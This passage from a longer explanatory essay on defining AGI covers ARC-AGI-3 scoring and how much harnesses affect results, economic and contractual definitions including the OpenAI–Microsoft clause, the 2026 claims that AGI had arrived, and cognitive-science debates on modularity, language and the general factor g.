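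The scoring reflects that definition. A system's score on each level is found by dividing the human number of actions by the system's own and squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. At launch, the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players. In its September analysis, ARC Prize used the median among players who finished the level. An average person would therefore score below 100%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester got 48%.

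This method measures experience quite well, since each action adds experience with the game, but it doesn't measure prior knowledge. The designers can keep cultural knowledge out of the games, but they can't control what a company has trained its model on, which might include thousands of similar games.

### How much the harness matters

The leading models all scored below 1% in March. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved an old open problem in mathematics. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and began dropping the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and its own short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

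OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had older material summarized instead of deleted. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. In the same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol then scored 95.4% with no change to its weights, although the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result.

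It is unclear how much these gains reflect the model's intelligence and how much they reflect people's. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case the skill came from the people who wrote the harness. Chollet told The Decoder that harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. By that rule OpenAI's two settings are acceptable. Zeng and colleagues' method is harder to classify because it supplies a strategy that people devised but no facts about particular games.

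GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which by then let a model carry forward notes it selected. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the setting allowed. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7% at every setting. Extra reasoning probably helped under the standard harness mostly by letting the model recover conclusions it had already reached and lost. The gap between the standard harness and the adapter therefore reflects memory within a game more than the ability to work out rules.

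The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. Astra can do this to some extent. Its notes included a shorthand it invented for recording object positions and the order of planned moves.

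Later models still show a gap. It is smaller than GPT-6 Astra's for the two models released in November, but larger for Gemini 4 Argon. The table combines Faisal's standard-harness scores for the later models with their scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which are adapter scores for the OpenAI and Google models.

| Model | Standard harness | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
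| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard one, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the leaderboard.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement took six months. ARC Prize calls it a major milestone, but says that a perfect score is not proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many other problems lack. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that could learn any skill a human can, so failure at games that people find easy shows that a system isn't AGI, but success shows only that it can learn games of this kind.

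For that reason the foundation keeps looking for tasks that people still learn more easily than machines. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't settle whether a system is AGI, and the series would naturally end when nobody can find more tasks that people learn more easily. For both reasons, the series has a defense if it is criticized for moving the target whenever a machine hits it.

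### Whether humans are general

Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, deny that it is general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to survival. Walking and recognizing objects are hard for machines but feel easy to people because survival depended on them. Chess feels hard, but even a modest program can play it better than any human, so Magnus Carlsen is good at it only compared with other humans. People also can't navigate by echo as bats do, and they don't notice most of their limitations because they can't imagine the tasks involved.

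Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

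People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. For example, a row of ten squares, each black or white, can form 1,024 patterns, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort those patterns into two groups. People can learn a rule such as "more black than white", but almost all the other sortings follow no rule, so people would have to memorize them pattern by pattern. Any machine would have to do the same, so these sortings don't reveal a specifically human weakness. Chess and echolocation are better evidence of one, because machines outperform people at chess and some animals outperform people at echolocation.

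Even the chess example is about skill more than learning. Programs that teach themselves chess typically play millions of games, far more than Carlsen could in a lifetime. By Chollet's definition, an engine that beats Carlsen can still be less intelligent than he is.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no system could be truly general. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. This is a good argument against the possibility of a machine that excels at everything, but it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments much more weight and ranks agents without requiring any of them to do well everywhere.

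Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also take on tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which tasks are "important", and most of those decisions will be based on human needs.

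That is a good reason to keep human breadth as the standard, even if "general" is an exaggeration. People can learn a wide range of things, and researchers can test that range by recruiting volunteers. Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison and not a definition. That is fair mathematically, but someone who asks whether a machine could learn their job is asking for a comparison with people.

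### Adding modalities and learning faster

Definitions based on learning make it harder to defend the claim that combining vision, language and reasoning produces AGI. If engineers join a trained vision network to a language model, the combined system can describe photographs, which the language model alone could not do. On Chollet's definition, the millions of images the vision network was trained on count as prior knowledge, and the new skill is no evidence that the system would learn an unfamiliar game any faster. The system's universal intelligence score might also barely change, since that measure gives the most weight to the simplest environments, few of which are likely to contain anything like a photograph.

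Adding a modality could still speed up learning if experience in one modality reduced the experience needed in another. For example, a system that had watched many objects fall might need fewer attempts to solve a written puzzle about stacking boxes. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens, because a system can gain abilities without getting faster at learning new ones.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores offer some indirect evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro could already handle images, language and multi-step reasoning in March, but it scored 0.37%. By November the best models scored close to 100%. Better vision is unlikely to be the main reason, since the games are presented as grids of numbers. Defenders of the strong version of the combination claim can argue that reasoning wasn't yet at human level in March. That may be partly true, but it doesn't explain Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, which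 came from letting the same model keep its earlier thoughts. As in GPT-5's profile, the missing ability was memory. It was easy to add here because the system needed it only until the end of a game. Lasting learning after training is a separate and harder problem.

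## AGI defined by economic work, and the claims that it has arrived

Some definitions of AGI are based on whether a system can do the work that people are paid for. How the system learned to do that work matters much less, as it does when an employer pays a worker.

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition has two parts. The system has to be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing every step. A model that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to prompt and correct it at each stage would fail the second part.

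In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) note that "humans" in such definitions could mean the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random. "Most" is also ambiguous, since it could mean most jobs or most of the wages paid. Suppose eight workers earn $30,000 each and two earn $150,000 each. A machine that could do only the two well-paid jobs would cover 20% of the jobs but 56% of the wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and thinks it will have arrived when AI can pass the "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. As Fletcher and Khan describe the test, an AI agent passes for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI.

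OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, so cleaning, nursing and construction presumably count. The value of work also changes when machines take it over. Clerks once earned a living by doing arithmetic, which hardly anyone pays for now. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people still get paid to do, the standard rises each time machines take over more of that work. A fixed list of the jobs that existed in 2018 would avoid this problem, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

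### The profit test and the Microsoft contract

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI, because under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose them once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the story from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

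The iPhone shows why profit doesn't measure generality. Apple has made far more than $100 billion from it, and nobody thinks a phone is generally intelligent. A narrow product can pass the test if enough people buy it for long enough. A general system could also fail the test if its owner gave it away, a government banned its sale, or rivals with equally good systems forced the price down to the cost of running it. The figure marked the point at which investors would have received their agreed return, which is sensible in a contract but seems strange as a definition of intelligence.

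In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

Six months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI. They run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the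 AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI at Microsoft's expense. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness. Now that the clause is gone, OpenAI can no longer escape a contract by declaring AGI, which removes one reason to distrust a declaration. But Microsoft also has less reason to challenge one, so announcing AGI has become easier.

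### Ability and adoption

A system may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job, so a definition of AGI based on what AI could do will give an earlier arrival date than one based on what AI is doing. Brockman gives one reason for the delay in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. For about two years, AI systems mostly reached other software through connectors that programmers had to write for each program, and many programs offered nothing to connect to. A model with the skill to update a company's records couldn't do so if the records were in one of those programs. Models that operate a screen, mouse and keyboard avoid this problem, but companies still have to decide what the model may do and who will supervise it.

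Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter economic standard than OpenAI's. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's median estimates were a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). For the full automation of labor, the 50% date was 2116.

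In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. This is probably a misreading, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The questions differed mainly in that one was about tasks and the other about occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how strongly wording affects forecasts than of how slowly companies adopt technology. The forecasts also change quickly. In the 2023 survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year, and the respondents hadn't seen any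 of the models released since 2023.

### The announcements of 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived. In March he cited the popularity of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He did so again in a post on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The post, quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors used to train Astra and another 400,000 "coming online next". Neither the popularity of agents nor the number of processors shows how general a system is.

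Brockman was more careful. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the launch on 3 September he said Astra might come to mark the arrival of AGI. He believed OpenAI had reached it, but left users to decide for themselves. In the Stratechery interview, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would recognize that AGI had arrived, and said that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He cared more about whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs than about how it stored its memories. This criterion is closer to the definitions based on learning than to the one in OpenAI's charter.

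OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally claim that Astra was AGI, and the published results don't settle whether it meets the charter's definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps. These results are good evidence of growing autonomy, but the charter's definition requires a system to outperform people, and a success rate alone doesn't show how well people would do on the same tasks.

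OpenAI's GDPval is a more relevant test, made up of work tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches points out that the company left it out of the launch materials. Astra fell in the rankings on GDPval-AA v2, which also covers 44 occupations, according to Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*. Even a top score wouldn't have been decisive, because GDPval consists of one-off tasks, while most jobs require keeping track of projects and people for months.

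Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. By the charter's standard, that speed could be enough for Astra to outperform him.

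By contrast, the consultancy Forrester classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts acknowledge that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, its collaboration is unreliable and it needs close supervision. That need for supervision makes it hard to describe Astra as "highly autonomous".

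### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted.

The oldest proposal is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The Lovelace Test asks whether a system can create something its designers can't explain by how they built the system. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and in the Employment Test, a machine has to do ordinary paid jobs.

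Researchers haven't tried many of these tests on Astra. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Diario TI describes the society's conclusion as cautious. The published evidence doesn't establish that Astra is AGI, but a missing result doesn't mean that Astra failed the test.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced that a more capable internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. A company's systems can therefore have, between them, all the abilities that the combination claim requires without any one system combining them.

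The comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, chose for a bet in 2024. The two would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a biography without inventing facts and learning a new video game within hours. Three are much harder: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

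*On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus as writing after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That seems too harsh for at least one of them, converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check, since Astra had just done this with a very difficult proof. Marcus could reply that the task covers arbitrary proofs, so one example isn't enough. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection has some merit, because a system that passes eight of the ten must pass at least one of the three hardest, which very few people could do.

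Two founders of Google DeepMind use standards that are even further apart. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. His long-standing forecast was that it had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Demis Hassabis has proposed asking whether a system trained only on the knowledge of 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described this test in October. The cutoff ensures that the system can't recall the answer. But almost every human would fail, so failure wouldn't show that a system lacks ordinary general intelligence. A system could also fail for lack of data, since far less text survives from before 1912 than today's models learn from.

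The table applies the main definitions to the systems of late 2026.

| Definition | What it asks | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended use of language (Agüera y Arcas) | Can the system do things nobody directly trained it to do? | Language models could by 2023 | Pass |
| Performance levels (Morris and colleagues) | Does it match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks? | Very strong in mathematics and coding, but no agreed full set of tasks | Not fully tested |
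| Ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Does it get full marks on ten human abilities? | 57% for GPT-5 | GPT-5 fails; later models not tested |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | How well does it achieve goals across all computable environments? | Nobody can compute the score | Untestable |
| Learning new tasks (ARC Prize) | Can it learn any skill a human can, as efficiently? | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Pass on these games with the adapter; other skills not tested |
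| OpenAI's charter | Does it outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy? | 41% to 73% on three tests of computer and office work | Not tested on whole jobs |
| Profit test | Can it generate about $100 billion in profit? | Payments stopped depending on AGI in April 2026 | No verdict |
| High-level machine intelligence | Can unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply? | No machine can do all of a plumber's work | Fail |
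| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Can it do eight of ten varied tasks? | At most a few successes | No pass so far |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Can it do the cognitive tasks people typically can? | No agreed full set of tasks; Legg's long-standing forecast was about a 50% chance by 2028 | Not fully tested |
| The 1911 test (Hassabis) | Could it derive general relativity from earlier knowledge? | No published trial | Not tested |

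Current AI systems meet only the least demanding definition without qualification, and they most clearly fail the one that requires the ability to do every task. For several of the definitions in between, it is unknown whether they qualify because nobody has run a suitable test.

Aguilera Briones found a similar pattern with evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks held up under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on human abilities or on learning. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions, because there was too little evidence of AI replacing human labor. The finding on learning is the most outdated, because scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen so much since then.

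### Whether to keep the term

Aguilera Briones thinks more evidence of this kind won't end the dispute. He compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who use these words competently keep disagreeing about them because the words express approval as well as describe things. Calling a machine generally intelligent is partly praise, and people disagree about which achievements deserve it.

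This explains why no benchmark score will satisfy everyone, but the argument is only partly about words. Sarma and colleagues find that experts who use the same definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially about when AGI will arrive. Evidence can also change the verdict once someone has fixed a definition, as it did for the ARC-AGI tests.

Aguilera Briones raises the more practical question of who has the authority to decide whether AGI has arrived. For six months, OpenAI and Microsoft had an arrangement for an expert panel to decide, although its decision would have bound only the two companies. Without such an arrangement, anyone with a large audience can announce that AGI has arrived, including the companies that profit from it.

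Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), arguing that the term creates an illusion of agreement about what researchers are trying to achieve and makes choices about values look technical. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, with a larger role for other disciplines and communities in choosing them. This is good advice for a research group, because it can measure a goal like "fewer errors in medical summaries" but not AGI. The advice helps less with questions about breadth. People who want to know whether one system could soon do most office jobs need some word for such a system, and a replacement for "AGI" would probably cause the same disputes.

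OpenAI itself has moved somewhat away from the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to Tech Trenches. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had. A little over four months later, however, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

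In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term "AGI" by comparing the pursuit of AGI to driving toward the Bay Area. Someone setting out from New York doesn't need to choose between San Francisco and San Jose until they get close, because most of the route is the same. Similarly, a forecaster in 2016 could reasonably discuss whether AGI was ten or fifty years away without choosing between the definitions in the table. By late 2026, the answer often depends on the definition, and anyone who writes a contract or a law around AGI needs a more precise one.

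The comparison also assumes that the different definitions of AGI will be met at around the same time. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI had arrived by 2023, while high-level machine intelligence requires machines that can fix a leaking pipe in an old house more cheaply than a plumber. The gap between those dates will look small if robotics catches up within a few years, but if it takes another thirty, two people who both said they were expecting AGI will have been expecting very different things.

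## Modular theories of the human mind

The human mind is the natural test of the premise that general intelligence consists of separable abilities. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how far the mind divides into parts. They disagree most about reasoning, the ability that matters most to the claim that combining vision, language and reasoning produces general intelligence.

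### Modular senses and a general reasoner

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the classic position in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, using "module" in a stricter sense than an engineer would. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use that database and current input from the senses, but not the rest of what the person knows. Fodor called this encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists eight other features he associated with modules, including speed and automatic operation, but encapsulation was the essential one.

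Fodor's simplest evidence is that illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so the visual system doesn't use that knowledge. Vision does need some background knowledge, because many different scenes could produce the same image on the retina, but it doesn't have access to everything the person knows. Fodor thought this limit was useful, since "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals". He put sentence recognition in the same class as vision, because a listener who knows a language can't choose to hear it as noise.

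Fodor argued that reasoning is not modular. A doctor puzzled by a rash may find the explanation in the patient's holiday, a new washing powder or a news report about caterpillars, and no list written in advance would cover everything relevant. Fodor compared such thinking to scientific discovery, in which evidence for a theory can come from an apparently unrelated field. He added that the plausibility of a belief depends on how well it fits with everything else a person believes. A system with only 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs of beliefs that might be relevant to each other, so checking them all is impractical.

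Fodor's view is a serious problem for the combination claim. If he is right, engineers could build vision and sentence recognition separately and then combine them, but they couldn't do the same with reasoning. A reasoning part limited to its own database couldn't use the information in the other parts, and one that could use all of it would already be most of a general intelligence. The claim might still be true, but it would mean only that adding vision and language to most of a general intelligence produces a general intelligence.

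Fodor also thought that nobody understood how such open-ended reasoning worked, but his pessimism has proved less accurate as a prediction about machines. Large language models often connect facts from distant fields, and each model stores all those facts in the same weights. That suggests machines can reason without encapsulation, but not that engineers can build the reasoning as a separate part.

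### A mind without a central reasoner

Marvin Minsky complained that AI had produced only "dumb specialists", but he thought that the human mind was itself made of even simpler ones. His 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes a child's tower-building as the work of a hierarchy of agents, none of which understands towers. An agent called Builder only switches on three others, Begin, Add and End. Add calls on Find, Get and Put, which rely on simpler agents that move the arm and grasp a block.

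Minsky used a good analogy to defend the idea that intelligence can come from unintelligent parts. No single board can hold a mouse, because the mouse can walk around it. Six boards nailed into a box can, because each board blocks one direction and the arrangement leaves no way out.

The agents don't need a central reasoner to settle their conflicts either. Suppose Builder is making a tower taller while another agent, Wrecker, is trying to knock it down. The longer they conflict, the weaker their shared superior, Play-with-Blocks, becomes against its own rivals. Eventually Eat or Sleep may take over, and the child leaves the blocks. *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end of Minsky's book, attributes human intelligence to "our vast diversity" of imperfect methods, because when one fails, people can usually switch to another.

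If Minsky is right, Fodor's obstacle disappears, because there is no general reasoner to build. But vision, language and reasoning would then be far too few parts. Minsky and Seymour Papert, working at MIT in the late 1960s, needed hundreds of small programs to get a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand to stack children's blocks. They wondered whether even a thousand such skills would let a child fill a pail with sand. The hundreds of programs are weaker evidence now that networks can learn skills nobody programmed by hand. Minsky's theory is also hard to test, since almost any behaviour could come from some society of agents. It is more useful for showing that a mind could work without a central reasoner than for showing that the human mind does.

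### Whether language joins the parts

If the mind has modules, something has to combine their results. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that language does this. She argues that human infants and other primates share a few specialized systems that deal with objects, agents, places and numbers. Other animals can use each system for its own purpose but have trouble combining them. People can combine a direction with a colour in one thought by saying "left of the blue wall".

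Carruthers (2002), in *The cognitive functions of language*, defends a similar view. He contrasts it with the more common view among cognitive scientists that language only carries thoughts into and out of the mind. His chapter *Thinking in language* suggests that sentences serve as a common language between partly modular systems. Each system would then need to translate only to and from sentences, not into every other system's private code.

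The best-known evidence comes from experiments on disorientation. In the original procedure, described by Hermer and Spelke (1996), experimenters showed rats where food was hidden in a rectangular enclosure, carried them around in a closed box and put them back to search. A rat that remembers "long wall on the left, short wall on the right" will find two diagonally opposite corners that match. The rats searched both about equally often, although each corner had its own pattern and scent.

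Hermer and Spelke found that young children made the same mistake. The children watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, turned around until they were disoriented, and then looked for the toy. One wall was a different colour, which was enough to tell the correct corner from the one diagonally opposite, but the children ignored it. Adults used the colour and went to the correct corner.

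Spelke's group then gave adults a second task to do while they searched. Adults who had to repeat speech as they heard it searched like the rats and the children, but adults who clapped along to a rhythm did not. The group concluded that repeating speech kept the adults from using language, and that without language they couldn't combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall.

Later experiments weakened this conclusion. Children too young to use "left" and "right" reliably did use the coloured wall when the room was four times as large. In a new version of the adult experiment, repeating speech caused the error only when people learned the location incidentally, not when they had explicit instructions. A spatial task interfered at least as much as the verbal one, and neither task interfered in a larger room. Even goldfish can combine shape and colour when the task is to escape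 from a tank. The review *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* adds that children improve both before and after the age at which they are supposed to learn the crucial words.

Language could still make combining information easier. Adults usually solve the problem without practice, while many animals need a lot of training. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only language can combine information.

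*Commentary on “The cognitive functions of language” by Peter Carruthers* also raises a difficulty with the theory itself, namely where concepts that belong to no particular module are stored. If a central system stores them, that system could combine the modules' results without language. If there is no such system, putting words in a row doesn't explain where the concepts came from.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

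Brain damage allows a more direct test, since it can destroy language but spare mathematical ability, as in the cases Musser reports. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence from people with severe aphasia, which leaves them unable to use or understand words and grammar. Some of them can also reason logically, find their way around and work out what another person believes.

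Reasoning can also be impaired while language is largely spared. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have an intellectual disability, but their language is close to typical. Some people with brain injuries struggle to solve problems but speak normally. Researchers call this pattern, together with the loss of language but not reasoning, a double dissociation. The two findings together are stronger evidence of separate systems than either alone, because if only language were ever lost, it might just be easier to damage than reasoning.

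Brain scans of healthy people also show that language and other kinds of thinking use largely different brain areas. Researchers first locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during meaningless strings, then measure activity there during other tasks. The language areas are almost inactive during arithmetic, logic puzzles, working memory tests and reading computer code. Most of these tasks activate a different set of areas, the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult problem. Thinking about other people's beliefs activates yet another set.

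These findings support the premise that abilities are separable in the case of language and reasoning. They also suggest that reasoning has more than one part, since social reasoning and mathematics depend largely on different brain networks. They count against Carruthers's proposal, because some people with aphasia can still combine information from different domains.

But the patients learned to speak before their injuries, so language might have helped to build abilities that no longer depend on it. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children whose parents don't sign, who can spend years with almost no language. This harms the children and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. So language isn't strictly necessary for these abilities. The delays still matter for anyone who wants to build a mind from parts, because two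 abilities can be separable in an adult brain even though each helped the other to develop.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features of an efficient code for communication. Common words tend to be short, and speakers tend to put related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. The linguist Noam Chomsky takes ambiguity as evidence that language is mainly for thinking, because it hinders communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words when the context makes the meaning clear, and that thoughts don't seem ambiguous. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects their conclusion and holds that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. His argument draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and the patients who reason without language are evidence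 against it.

A machine might still be able to learn to reason from text. People write their reasoning down, so a network trained on their writing may pick up much more than a person's language areas contain.

### Why scores on all mental tests correlate

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common, such as vocabulary and rotating shapes in the mind. This is surprising if abilities are separate. Charles Spearman reported such correlations in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found them since. The general factor, g, is derived from these correlations. Kovacs and Conway (2016) write in *Process Overlap Theory* that g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores across a varied set of tests.

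g describes differences between people, and Kovacs and Conway point out that it does not directly describe what happens inside any one person. The last survivor of a meteor strike could still think but would have no g, because there would be nobody to compare them with. So g does not by itself show that everyone has one general ability and uses it on every test, although that is the simplest explanation and would count against the premise that abilities are separable.

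Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general ability. Suppose each test draws on ten independent mental processes, all equally important, and any two tests have four of them in common. Scores on any two tests will then correlate at 0.4. A statistician who analyses a set of such tests will find a general factor, but can't tell from the statistics alone whether the correlations come from a single ability or from shared processes.

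Evidence from brain damage and test scores can help show whether mental abilities share a single source, called g. Damage to one area of the brain may ruin a person's spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, which shouldn't happen if both came from one source. Over the twentieth century, scores on tests of reasoning with abstract patterns rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose only two or three points in half a century. Defenders of g can reply that these changes affected specific abilities and not g itself. Kovacs and Conway think the effects of brain damage are harder to explain.

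Their own account, process overlap theory, resembles Thomson's but gives some processes a special role. Every test requires processes specific to its content, such as knowledge of words or a sense of shape. Nearly every test also requires executive processes, which keep the goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Because so many tests share these executive processes, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

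In the theory's mathematical model, strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in the other. As a simplified example, if a person's executive processes work well enough on only 50% of the questions in a vocabulary test, that person can't get more than about half of them right, even with a perfect vocabulary. If the executive processes and the specific processes each work well enough on 90% of the questions, the success rate is about 81%. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on every kind of test.

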